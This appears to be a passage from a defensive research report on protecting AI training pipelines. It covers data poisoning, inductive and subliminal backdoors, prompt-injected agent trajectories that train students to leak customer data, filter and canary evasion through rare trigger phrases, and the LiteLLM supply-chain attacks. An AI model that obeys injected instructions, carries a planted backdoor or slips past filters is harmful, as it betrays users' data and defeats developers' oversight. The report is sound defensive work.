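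The behaviour, a stated preference for a religion, was also much milder than sabotage. The strength of the effect varied unpredictably. In a later test on newer student models, the Reagan data moved Qwen3-14B to 96% and Gemma-4-12B to 6%. Draganov and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. The samples looked harmless to them, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

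Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. Open-ended prompts transmit it better than factual ones, which suggests that small choices of wording and framing carry it. Oddly, when the team pushed the teacher's internal activations towards the target and left the openly biased answers in the data, the students usually picked up less of the bias. A filter designed to remove open bias may therefore miss what transmits the preference.

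#### Inductive backdoors

In an ordinary backdoor, the training data contains the trigger next to the bad behaviour, so a reviewer who finds one example has found the attack. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that neither the trigger nor the behaviour has to appear in the data, because a model can generalise from narrow facts to a whole persona. In one experiment, training on facts about Hitler led a model to adopt his persona. In another, models trained on outdated bird names from the 19th century sometimes behaved as if they lived then. An "inductive backdoor" uses this kind of generalisation to supply the trigger, the behaviour or both.

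A defender who already suspects the right persona can find the samples that plant an inductive backdoor. Draganov and colleagues ran their fully informed judge on two datasets from this work, the Hitler facts and a set about Israeli dishes, and it flagged every poisoned sample in both with almost no false alarms. This qualifies Banerjee and Aarne's statement that they know of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. But the possible personas are endless, and it is hard to tell which one to check from facts that are individually true and harmless.

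### Poisoned environments for agents

Developers increasingly train AI agents on recordings of other agents at work. A strong teacher model browses websites or uses software tools, the developer keeps the successful runs, and a cheaper student model learns to imitate them. Boisvert and colleagues tested what happens if an attacker controls a page or tool that the teacher uses. The attacker hides instructions there, the teacher follows them, and the recording of its mistake becomes a training example without the attacker ever editing the dataset directly.

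The experiment used two standard benchmarks. In a simulated shop, about 200 of 4,000 training samples were poisoned, and the resulting agent leaked a customer's details in every test where the hidden text appeared. On a set of realistic websites, 1,242 of about 54,000 samples were poisoned, and the agent leaked data 91.65% of the time. Those web recordings had already passed two rounds of checks in which other models rated whether each run made sense.

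An agent may obey hidden instructions (prompt injection) even without poisoning. Before training, the student models did so in 17% of the shop tests and 41% of the web tests. After training on poisoned data, they did so reliably. They also got better at their normal tasks, so a developer monitoring the success rate would have seen an improvement.

Putting 40 poisoned samples straight into the shop data had no effect, and 80 produced a leak about 1% of the time, but 100 did so 97% of the time. A filter that removes half the poisoned samples might therefore stop an attack completely or make no difference, depending on how many the attacker inserted.

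AprielGuard, the best filter on the web data, caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples, which would leave about 380. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough for the attack to work, because 225 samples had some effect in another test. But that test used direct poisoning, and 225 was the smallest number at which the attack worked at all. They did not retrain an agent on the filtered data, so how well the attack would survive this filter is unknown.

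Further training did not remove the backdoor. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised the task success rate from about 35% to 45% but left the attack success rate at 99.6%, because the reward depended only on finishing the task, which the agent could do while leaking data. The models had at most 32 billion parameters. The attack requires a tool that can send data out, so blocking such tools prevents it, but does not prevent similar attacks, such as deleting records.

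### The DeepSeek R1 claim

The evidence that Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories is weak, though this would be the most important field case if confirmed. Banerjee and Aarne cite a single article, *Poison in the Pipeline*, and Pliny is one of its two authors. The main source for the attack's success is therefore the person who claims to have carried it out. Banerjee's own post describes only the inadvertent Grok 4 case.

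Establishing the claim would require ruling out several simpler explanations. R1 might have complied with the same requests without the special text. The text might also work as an ordinary jailbreak on models that never trained on it. Or, if the chatbot could search the web, it might have found Pliny's text while answering, which would be prompt injection rather than poisoning.

These explanations are testable. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so researchers can run the model offline, where it cannot search the web. They could compare its refusals on prompts containing the exact trigger, a similar-looking string, or neither, as Souly and colleagues did for their own backdoors. They could then repeat the comparison on a model whose training data predates the repositories. If only R1's refusals changed, and only with the exact trigger, poisoning would be the most likely explanation. Only DeepSeek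 could prove that the text was in the training data.

The claim is plausible, since one person can publish far more than 250 documents and many repositories contain copies of popular text. But it is unconfirmed, and the reported behavior may turn out to be a jailbreak. The laboratory results are enough to justify defending against poisoning without relying on this anecdote.

### Filtering, tracing and targeted search

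Filtering works well against crude poison but badly against subtler kinds. The first six rows of the table below come from tests by Draganov and colleagues, and the last two from Boisvert and colleagues. An "informed" judge is a language model that is given a full description of the attack.

| Poisoned data | Detector | Poison caught | Harmless data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | Word counts | 100% | 0% |
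| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | Uninformed judge | 100% | 6% |
| Facts about Hitler | Informed judge | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Word counts | 0% | 0% |
| Israeli dishes | Informed judge | 100% | 0% |
| Phantom Transfer | Uninformed judge | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Agent runs on poisoned web pages | AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% |
| Agent runs with a poisoned tool | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20.8% | 50.3% |

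On Phantom Transfer, the uninformed judge did worse than chance, flagging a larger share of clean data than of poisoned data. The false-positive rates would also be a serious problem at scale. A 6% rate is tolerable for a fine-tuning set of 50,000 samples, because people can read the 3,000 flagged samples, but it would mean flagging 6 trillion tokens of the 100-trillion-token corpus. Even the informed judge's 0.07% rate would mean flagging 70 billion. The false-positive rates of zero come from small test sets, which provide little evidence about rates of a few per million.

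Tracing takes the opposite approach. It starts from bad behaviour in a trained model and looks for the data responsible. Many methods, usually called data attribution, build on the weight update described earlier. If the software takes one training step on document *d*, the loss on some output *q* changes by roughly

Δ*L*(*q*) ≈ −*η* × ∇*L*(*d*) · ∇*L*(*q*)

where ∇*L* lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. A large positive product means that *d* made *q* more likely. An investigator could rank the documents by this score and read the ones at the top, whatever they appear to be about.

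That independence from content is attractive, but computing ∇*L*(*d*) for every document takes about as much work as training on the whole corpus once more. The investigator also needs a bad output to start from, and may not have one if the trigger is hidden. The poisoned documents might rank highly for an ordinary backdoor, because few others mention the trigger, but the effect of Phantom Transfer is probably spread over thousands of samples, so no single one would stand out. Banerjee and Aarne list attribution among the tools for auditing data but consider the whole field badly underdeveloped.

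A related result on subliminal learning is more encouraging. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), whose work Nief and colleagues describe, found that a teacher model's bias passes to the student through a few "divergent" tokens, where the biased teacher would predict something different from an unbiased one. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect vanished. A defender would have to guess the bias to make this comparison, but the result shows that a model's predictions can reveal poison that isn't visible in the text.

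Targeted search narrows the problem by assuming that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. Banerjee and Aarne ask whether someone worried about insecure code, for example, could reliably find the samples that train a model to write it. They expect this to be easier than general filtering because the list of catastrophic behaviours may be short. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, similarly suggests letting defenders test for a specific hidden goal, such as loyalty to a named president.

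In experiments so far, knowing the target was enough to find the Hitler and Israeli-dishes data but not the Phantom Transfer data, where the judge knew the subject and still missed at least 94% of the samples. Draganov and colleagues also trained a small classifier on real samples from their own attacks. It distinguished the four subjects and clean data with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini but none of the other three. The samples therefore contain some detectable signal, but too little to classify them individually. Methods that compare whole datasets might do better, since a faint bias adds up over thousands of samples.

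If the trigger is unknown, current methods cannot find a few hundred poisoned documents in a trillion-token corpus with few enough false positives for people to check the results. They cannot identify Phantom Transfer samples by their content even when the target is known, and they cannot reliably trace a hidden behaviour in a frontier model back to the documents that caused it. Nobody has measured how many missed documents it takes to compromise a model at frontier scale or after full post-training, so developers have no basis for deciding how good their filters need to be.

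## Controlling changes to training data and its filters

Filters will miss some poisoned documents, so a developer needs a way to trace and remove them later. The developer also has to stop people from weakening the filters or altering the data after filtering. Banerjee and Aarne set out most of the measures, which overlap heavily with those in *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

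### Recording where the data came from

A crawler should save a copy of each page it receives, along with the address and the time. The address alone is not enough, because whoever controls it can change what it returns.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that attackers could change the contents of image datasets that maintainers publish as lists of web addresses and captions. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets of this kind. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that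 someone had used this attack and found none.

After researchers warned them about poisoning, the maintainers of six datasets published a SHA-256 hash for each image so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. This works but is wasteful. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Many of the rest had probably been resized or re-encoded, which changes an image's hash just as poisoning does. A developer that keeps its own copy from the start avoids this problem.

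The time of collection matters because an attacker may need to control a page only briefly. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a known schedule, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it. They proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying any reversions that trusted moderators make in that time. By their figures, this would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The delay would not help with ordinary web pages, which have no moderators.

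Since 2023, researchers have shown that poison can also enter through pages whose owners are entirely honest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies most of the text in many training datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated adding poisoned comments. About 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filters modelled on Olmo 3's:

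0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 pages, or about 6,300 if they try only pages that have comments. Both figures are optimistic for the attacker, since Graf and colleagues did not post on live sites, where moderators would delete some comments. Still, a source record may reveal little about such an attack, because the address belongs to a reputable site even though a stranger wrote the text.

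Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI use to waste crawlers' time or feed them flawed text and code. They found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a published pre-training dataset. That is more than the 250 documents that created a backdoor in the laboratory, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe any shared trigger, so these documents are more likely to add a little noise than to create a backdoor. A developer that has recorded the web addresses of its training pages can remove such pages once somebody identifies their source.

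For synthetic data, the record should identify the model that wrote each sample (the teacher). Banerjee and Aarne recommend this as a precaution against subliminal learning, and would be especially suspicious of text written by the model being trained. Phantom Transfer suggests that text from unrelated models isn't necessarily safe. The record also lets the developer find everything a teacher wrote if it turns out to be compromised. It should include the hash of the teacher's weights and its system prompt, because somebody could have swapped either for just a few days.

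### Logging every transformation

Between collection and training, programs extract text, remove duplicates, and filter and rewrite the data. The developer should log each step so that investigators can later work out which one let poisoned data through or added it. NSA recommends storing every lasting change as an entry in an append-only ledger, signed by the person who made the change.

Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving everything about every training step, including the weights and the batch of data, would create major storage bottlenecks. Records of the data alone should be easier to store. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document and 4 bytes per token, the 100-trillion-token corpus from the previous section would contain 100 billion documents and 400 terabytes of text. Logging ten changes to each document, at 100 bytes per change, would take another 100 terabytes.

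The developer could instead log changes by shard (a file that holds one slice of the dataset). With one-gigabyte shards, this shrinks the log to about 400 megabytes. The log would record only which version of which program processed each shard, so an investigator would have to rerun that program on the original input to see what happened to a particular document. Logging by shard seems the better choice if the developer can store the raw crawl, which may be several times larger than the finished corpus.

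### Freezing and storing the dataset

When processing is finished, the developer freezes the dataset by computing and signing one hash that covers all of it. The usual method is a hash tree, in which the software hashes each shard, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains.

This example uses four shards with invented values and a toy hash. The hash combines a left value *a* and a right value *b* by taking the remainder when 31*a* + *b* is divided by 997.

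| Value | When frozen | After someone alters one record in shard C |
|---|---|---|
| Shard A | 412 | 412 |
| Shard B | 87 | 87 |
| Shard C | 655 | 118 |
| Shard D | 230 | 230 |
| A and B combined | 895 | 895 |
| C and D combined | 595 | 897 |
| Root | 424 | 726 |

The root no longer matches the signed value of 424, so the developer knows something has changed. To find the change, the developer works down the tree. The value for A and B is the same as before, the value for C and D is different, and below that only C differs. With 400,000 shards this takes about 19 steps, and a smaller tree inside the shard can identify the record. The toy hash has only 997 possible values, so a forger could easily find a different record that gives the same root, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

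The tree should also cover the settings that determine how often and in what order the training software reads each shard. Otherwise an insider could train the model on a few bad documents a hundred times without altering any data.

The frozen shards then go into write-once storage, which accepts new files but doesn't let anyone overwrite old ones. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend approval by several people for any change, copies in distant locations, and regular re-hashing. The copies are needed because re-hashing can detect damage but not repair it. They should not all be under one administrator's account, or someone who stole one password could destroy them all. NSA acknowledges that a developer may have to delete some material, so the storage has to allow deletions. Each deletion should produce a new version with its own signed root.

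Reading and re-hashing 400 terabytes at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 11 hours, so a developer could easily check everything once a week. Hashing a random 1% of the shards each day would take less computation, but would take about 100 days on average to find a single altered shard. The most useful time to check is when the training software loads the data, because somebody could change a shard after the weekly check. If this check fails, NSA advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database.

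These checks show only that the data has not changed since the developer froze it. If poisoned documents entered the dataset in January and the developer froze it in March, the signed root covers those documents and every later check will pass. But when better detectors become available, the developer can use them to search the frozen copy, which is exactly the data the model learned from.

### What a data vendor can prove

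A vendor can sign each delivery so that the buyer can check that the file did not change in transit. It can also log which account wrote each record, when, and who reviewed it. Linking the log entries with hashes prevents anyone from editing them unnoticed. A buyer who finds bad examples can then remove everything else from the same account.

Such a log proves much less about the person using the account. An annotator might rent the account out, paste in a chatbot's answers or take a bribe, and the records would look the same. NSA suggests that buyers require vendors to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material, but a vendor who hasn't noticed a compromise can truthfully certify this. Banerjee and Aarne say more research is needed on how vendors can credibly assure buyers, for example through auditable custody records.

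A 2026 breach at Mercor showed how exposed these vendors are. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed that it was among thousands of victims of that spring's compromise of LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim, and reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets were unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation, a spokesman confirmed to the Wall Street Journal (Bindley, 2026).

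These accounts describe theft and report no altered training data. But an intruder at one vendor may be able to reach, and perhaps alter, data intended for several frontier developers. Customers who had kept hashes of earlier deliveries could rule out later changes to those files, but not changes to data that Mercor was still preparing. An intruder who stole a vendor's signing key could sign altered files, so vendors should keep that key away from machines that run ordinary third-party packages.

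The breach also showed that keeping custody records can put contractors' privacy at risk. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions, and the exposed information included contractors' biometrics and screenshots of their computers. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it trained clients' models on material other companies might own. Mercor disputes the claims. Screenshots and biometric checks are probably among the best evidence a vendor could have of who wrote a record, but they could also show an attacker whom to bribe or impersonate. Deleting them after a few weeks would limit the harm, but would leave little to examine if someone discovered poisoned data a year later.

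### Protecting the filters

An attacker who cannot get poisoned data past a filter may try to change the filter. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between replacing the filter with a less accurate one and degrading it during development, for example by poisoning its own training data. To prevent replacement, the pipeline should run only filters with an approved signature that covers both the code and the thresholds. It should also log the filter's hash for every shard it processes.

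Signing doesn't help against degradation, because the developer would sign the degraded filter. So the filter's training data needs the same records and frozen copies as the main model's. Before approving a new version of the filter, engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same large sample and read the documents that only the old one caught.

If the filter is itself a model, its developers can add a fingerprint by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret, harmless inputs. Someone who can query the filter but can't see its files, such as a customer whose vendor does the filtering, can then use those inputs to check whether it has been replaced. With 20 inputs, a substitute that has an even chance of matching each answer has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching them all. A fingerprint is weaker evidence than a hash, since an attacker who slightly fine-tunes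 the genuine filter may leave the fingerprint intact.

#### Secrecy and separate teams

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep filters secret so that attackers cannot test poisoned data against them. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. When they ran the output of crawler traps through public filtering rules, a trivial change to the punctuation raised the share of text that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%. An attacker with a copy of a filter can find such weaknesses by trial and error.

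Keeping a filter secret helps less against poisoned data that already looks ordinary. Zhang and colleagues also tested Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers deliberately flawed code. Its output passed a public code filter 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real code, so an attacker would have gained very little by studying that filter.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out a filter's mistakes. The NSA would like model providers to describe their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A developer could reasonably publish its general method and measured error rates, and show the thresholds, weights and test samples only to an independent auditor.

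Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work within the company so that, for instance, the team that removes spam doesn't know how another team looks for hidden messages. They have doubts about this because it makes people less productive, which could lead to worse filters, and because it concentrates power in the few researchers who understand the whole pipeline. Those researchers would also be the most valuable people for a foreign state to recruit. It may be better to let the filter engineers share what they know and have somebody else run the tests.

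#### How a compromised filter could pass a canary test

A canary is a known-bad sample that the developer plants in the incoming data to test whether the filter catches it. Someone outside the filter team should write the canaries, mix them into the normal flow and keep a list. The developer needs that list to remove any canary that gets through, or the test could poison the model. The test also needs harmless samples, because a filter that rejected everything would catch every canary.

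Canaries easily reveal serious damage to a filter. Out of 1,000 canaries, a filter that catches 99.9% should miss about one, while a filter that catches 90% would miss about 100. A fall from 99.9% to 99.8% is much harder to detect, since the expected number of misses only rises from one to two. Yet on the previous section's figures, that fall would halve the number of documents the attacker has to publish, from 250,000 to 125,000. To detect it reliably, the developer would need about 10,000 canaries, of which an undamaged filter would miss about 10 and the damaged one about 20.

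A targeted change to the filter can go undetected no matter how many canaries the developer uses. Suppose an attacker changes the filter only so that it accepts any document containing a certain rare phrase. None of the canaries contains the phrase, so the filter catches 99.9% of them both before and after the change. The attacker then needs only 250 documents containing the phrase, and the filter accepts all of them. The 99.9% catch rate is accurate for the developer's samples but doesn't apply to the attacker's documents.

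Cheating is even easier if the canaries leak, because an insider with the list could make the filter flag those exact samples and let all similar poison through. If the canaries arrive in a separate test batch, a compromised filter could also work properly on that batch alone. Writing fresh canaries and mixing them into live data makes both tricks harder, but does not protect against the rare phrase. A second filter, built by different people from different data, is a better defence against that. The attacker would then have to compromise both filters, and engineers could read the documents on which they disagree.

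Canaries also cannot test for poison that no filter yet catches, such as Phantom Transfer samples. Current methods cannot show that a dataset was clean when the developer froze it, or that the person behind a vendor's account wrote a record honestly. They also cannot rule out that a filter exempts a kind of document that nobody thought to test.

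## Securing the software used to train and serve models

A developer with clean data still has to process it with software mostly from outside the company. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages in a typical AI stack. This is an underestimate, because they did not trace the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects and could not count software that programs find on a machine at run time, such as accelerator drivers. Dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line that the builders of such a stack choose.

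### From a training script to a running server

A researcher's training script relies on a framework such as PyTorch, which turns the model's arithmetic into operations for accelerators. A communication library, usually Nvidia's NCCL, combines the weight adjustments that thousands of accelerators compute separately. Below that, CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips) and a driver pass instructions to the hardware. The developer packs most of this into a container, which bundles a program with the software it needs, and often starts from a base image that Nvidia supplies. An experiment tracker records the settings and losses of each run. After training, a compiler may convert the model into a form suited to a particular chip, and an inference server loads the model and uses it to respond to user requests.

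The damage from tampering would depend on which component was compromised. A compromised communication library could corrupt every update to the weights. A compromised tracker could show a normal loss curve for a run that was going wrong, and a compromised inference server could alter a model's answers without changing its weights. Legitimate updates to this software already have wide effects. Cesarano and Monperrus note that when Nvidia patches a base image, the change affects every training job and service built on it.

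Build servers are probably the most dangerous part of the chain. They assemble code into packages and containers, so they hold credentials for the systems that receive them. One build system may publish packages, export checkpoints and deploy the live service's settings.

Many companies rely on scanners to find known flaws in this software, but scanners handle AI software badly. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Tencent laboratory, explains that the standard databases have few entries for AI tools, and that a scanner must also work out whether the installed version is older than the one that fixed the flaw. The inference program llama.cpp numbers its builds like "b7824", and other projects use a "latest" label that moves to each new release. A scanner built for ordinary version numbers may stop with an error or give the wrong answer without warning.

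### Where ordinary defences stop working

Reproducible builds are the strongest defence for ordinary software. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, so an outsider can check a program by recompiling it and comparing hashes. If the hashes differ, either somebody tampered with the build or it was not reproducible.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that trained weights cannot be verified by repeating the training run and comparing hashes. Accelerators add up long lists of numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In standard 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Such differences compound over millions of steps, so two honest runs end with different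 weights, and a hash mismatch does not show tampering. Deterministic replay tries to remove this variation, but it is not yet common practice.

The usual alternative is build provenance, a signed record of how a file was made. Two common systems are in-toto, which records each step of a process, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how trustworthy the record is. At the higher SLSA levels, the build service writes and signs the record itself and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building. Cesarano and Monperrus rightly object that an attacker who controls the training cluster can get a valid record for a poisoned model, so the developer has to trust whoever signs the records. They also object that both systems assume each file has a single parent, whereas a model made by merging others has several. This seems too strong, since a SLSA record can list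 many inputs.

One proposal is to split the pipeline so that hash checks cover the steps that always give the same output from the same input, such as preparing data or converting file formats. Only the training step then depends on a signed account of what happened. This division seems sensible, and it also means that standard defences should work for most of the stack, which is ordinary code. Both LiteLLM compromises of 2026 exploited ordinary weaknesses.

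### March 2026: a poisoned scanner

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, attackers stole a privileged token from the Trivy project. Trivy's maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March but replaced only some of their credentials. On 19 March the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's build-pipeline plug-in to malicious code and released a malicious new version of the scanner. The malicious code collected credentials before starting the real scan, so the pipelines that ran it appeared to finish normally.

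JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes how LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest Trivy on every run, without a fixed version or a checksum. Five days later, poisoned releases of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised and that no malicious code entered the project's main branch. Cesarano and Monperrus cite this as a case where a legitimate build system put valid signatures on malicious code. Based on LiteLLM's update, it looks more like an upload that bypassed the normal release process, and Cesarano and Monperrus's description fits the October attack better.

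A mistake by the attackers exposed the March release of LiteLLM. Their malware ran whenever Python started, and it started more copies of Python, each of which ran the malware again. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, this filled the memory of a computer whose user, McMahon, traced the problem to the package and published his findings. Snyk reports that the release was online for about three hours, while G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) reports about 40 minutes. Either was long enough for the attackers to steal data. Help Net Security reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

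In May the Mini Shai-Hulud worm put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was Mistral AI's Python library. Its malware ran only when a program loaded the library, so LiteLLM, which calls Mistral's service directly instead of using the library, was unaffected. Removing packages that a system doesn't need is an easy and underrated defence.

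### October 2026: an old key and a relaxed rule

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but an intruder got past all of the new controls in October. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists those controls as a private release repository, signed container images, publishing without stored passwords, and a rule that only an account tied to one particular office laptop could publish.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that somebody at the company committed to a public repository in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* gives the sequence from their analysis:

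1. On 27 May a configuration file went public with the master key to an experimental platform for running AI agents. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked this one.
2. On 10 October the intruder used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. It belonged to an owner of the organisation and had no limits on its use, so the intruder gained control of every repository.
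3. The intruder then added code that made the build servers reveal their secrets, which produced similar tokens for two engineers.
4. Earlier in the week of the release, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. IT-Administrator explains that this was meant to get daily bug fixes to customers.
5. On 21 October the intruder triggered the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

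The approval step checked for two accounts, and one intruder controlled both. PyPI quarantined the package after 101 minutes, by which time users had downloaded it about 49,000 times. Its malicious code ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. LiteLLM first suspected a recently patched flaw in an internal server, but two days later it corrected its explanation, naming the key from May as the cause.

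LiteLLM says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. A valid signature shows that a file came from the official pipeline, but in this case an intruder was operating that pipeline.

These attacks stole credentials. Nobody has reported that any of them led to a poisoned model, and Martin writes that, as of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the second LiteLLM release. But the same access would have let the intruder change what the software does.

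### What each defence would have stopped

The table applies five common defences to the two LiteLLM attacks. The judgments are this report's own and assume that somebody performs the check.

| Defence | March | October | How an attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning versions by hash | Keeps the bad scanner out of LiteLLM's pipeline | Protects users pinned to an older version | Wait until users next update |
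| Private mirror with a delay | Blocks the scanner and the bad releases | Blocks the bad release | Write something nobody notices during the delay |
| Short-lived credentials | A stolen publishing token soon stops working | The key from May expires before October | Use the credential at once, inside the pipeline |
| Build provenance | An upload from outside the pipeline has no valid record | The record names the wrong source repository | Put the bad code in the genuine repository |
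| Independent rebuilding | The rebuilt package differs from the published one | The same | The same, or compromise a tool that both builders use |

#### Pinning and private mirrors

Pinning means telling the installer exactly which version to fetch. LiteLLM's official container did this in March, and its users were unaffected. In the Trivy attack, the attackers moved version labels that people already trusted, so pinning to a label is not enough. Pinning to a hash prevents this kind of redirection.

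Pinning may also explain why the October release did not spread further. Help Net Security cites an estimate of 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week. At that rate there would be about 230,000 in 101 minutes, so the 49,000 bad downloads were roughly a fifth of the total. The rest presumably went to machines configured to install a particular older version. This estimate is rough because downloads vary by time of day and one company's test servers may account for thousands of them.

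*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from Mozilla.ai, recommends that production systems use a private mirror, which is a company's own copy of a registry that serves only approved versions. Reviewers could not read the code in every update, because they would face about 126 updates a day if each of the 11,508 packages in the typical stack had one every three months. In practice, the company would mostly hold new versions back for some days to see whether anybody else reports a problem. That would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, which were available for hours. It also delays urgent security fixes, so somebody needs the authority to let those through early, and an attacker may disguise malware as an urgent fix.

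#### Short-lived credentials

The master key was still valid 136 days after it became public. If it had expired after 90 days, the attacker would have needed another way in. In the Trivy case too, the maintainers knew that credentials had been exposed but replaced only some of them. Automatic expiry is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone correctly listing every credential that needs replacing.

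The Mozilla.ai post describes going further with PyPI's "trusted publishers" system, in which maintainers hold no publishing token and the registry accepts packages only from the project's build pipeline. The October attack contradicts the post's conclusion that a compromised developer account cannot publish a malicious package under this system. LiteLLM had already adopted it, and the intruder used developers' accounts to operate the pipeline. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, where the pipeline gets a temporary certificate for each release. This prevents theft of the key but would not have stopped the October attack, because the intruder did not need to steal the key.

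#### Provenance and rebuilding

Checking the provenance records against the expected values would have exposed the October release. The build record for the container image gave its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". A person might easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program that compares the two names would reject the image.

An intruder with an owner's access could have avoided this by placing the malware in the genuine repository, which would have made the provenance record correct. But the malicious code would then have been public, and reviewers or automated tools might have found it. Provenance is therefore useful even when attackers can get around it, because it prevents them from keeping the code out of public view.

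Rebuilding a package also relies on comparing the source with the product. The public source code for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware, so anyone who built the package from that code would have got a different file from the one on PyPI. For a frontier developer, the best arrangement is probably two build systems under separate administrators, with a rule that nothing reaches the training cluster unless the hashes of their outputs match. An intruder who took over one system and altered its output would then cause a mismatch.

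Building software on two systems and comparing the hashes takes work, because many programs record the time of compilation or the name of a folder, which makes their hashes differ between builds. It is also impossible for software whose source is secret, which includes much of CUDA. And if both systems use the same compromised compiler, their hashes will match. Ken Thompson described the extreme case in 1984, a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the login program and inserts its own malicious code whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The source code of both programs then contains no sign of the attack. Using different compilers on the two systems helps, but their outputs will differ for harmless reasons, so a simple comparison of hashes no longer works.

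### Sabotage that looks like a bug

All five defences check whether files are authentic. They do not protect against a harmful change that a trusted contributor makes openly in the source code and that reviewers take for an improvement or an honest mistake.

Past accidents at LiteLLM suggest that such a change could be hard to notice. In July 2026 an edit stopped a cost-saving cache from working properly for some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Every request still succeeded and every answer was correct, but the cache's success rate fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and affected teams spent two to three times as much per day. The fix came after six days. In another incident, a one-line change made a record of failed requests roughly double in size with each retry, until one customer's servers ran out of memory.

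Both were accidents, but the July edit would have been model sabotage if an attacker had made it. Such a change contains nothing that a malware scanner would detect.

Performance tests help somewhat. A developer can run the same small training job before and after every update and compare the speed, memory use and final loss. This would catch a change that slows all training jobs by 10%, but probably not one that takes effect only in jobs using thousands of accelerators.

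### Changes after the model has been checked

Evaluators usually test a model in one form, and engineers then convert it into another to serve it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the converted file often keeps the original's name although its numerical behaviour differs. A hash of the tested weights can't verify the converted file, and differences between the tested and served models can arise at several points.

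#### Files that run code

Model files in pickle, a common Python format, can contain instructions that the computer carries out as it loads the file. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Frontier developers are also exposed, since their researchers download open models for comparison or to filter data. Developers can prevent this by accepting only formats such as safetensors, which store just numbers and a short description. Some models also come with their own loading code, which needs the same review as any other outside software.

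#### Rounding

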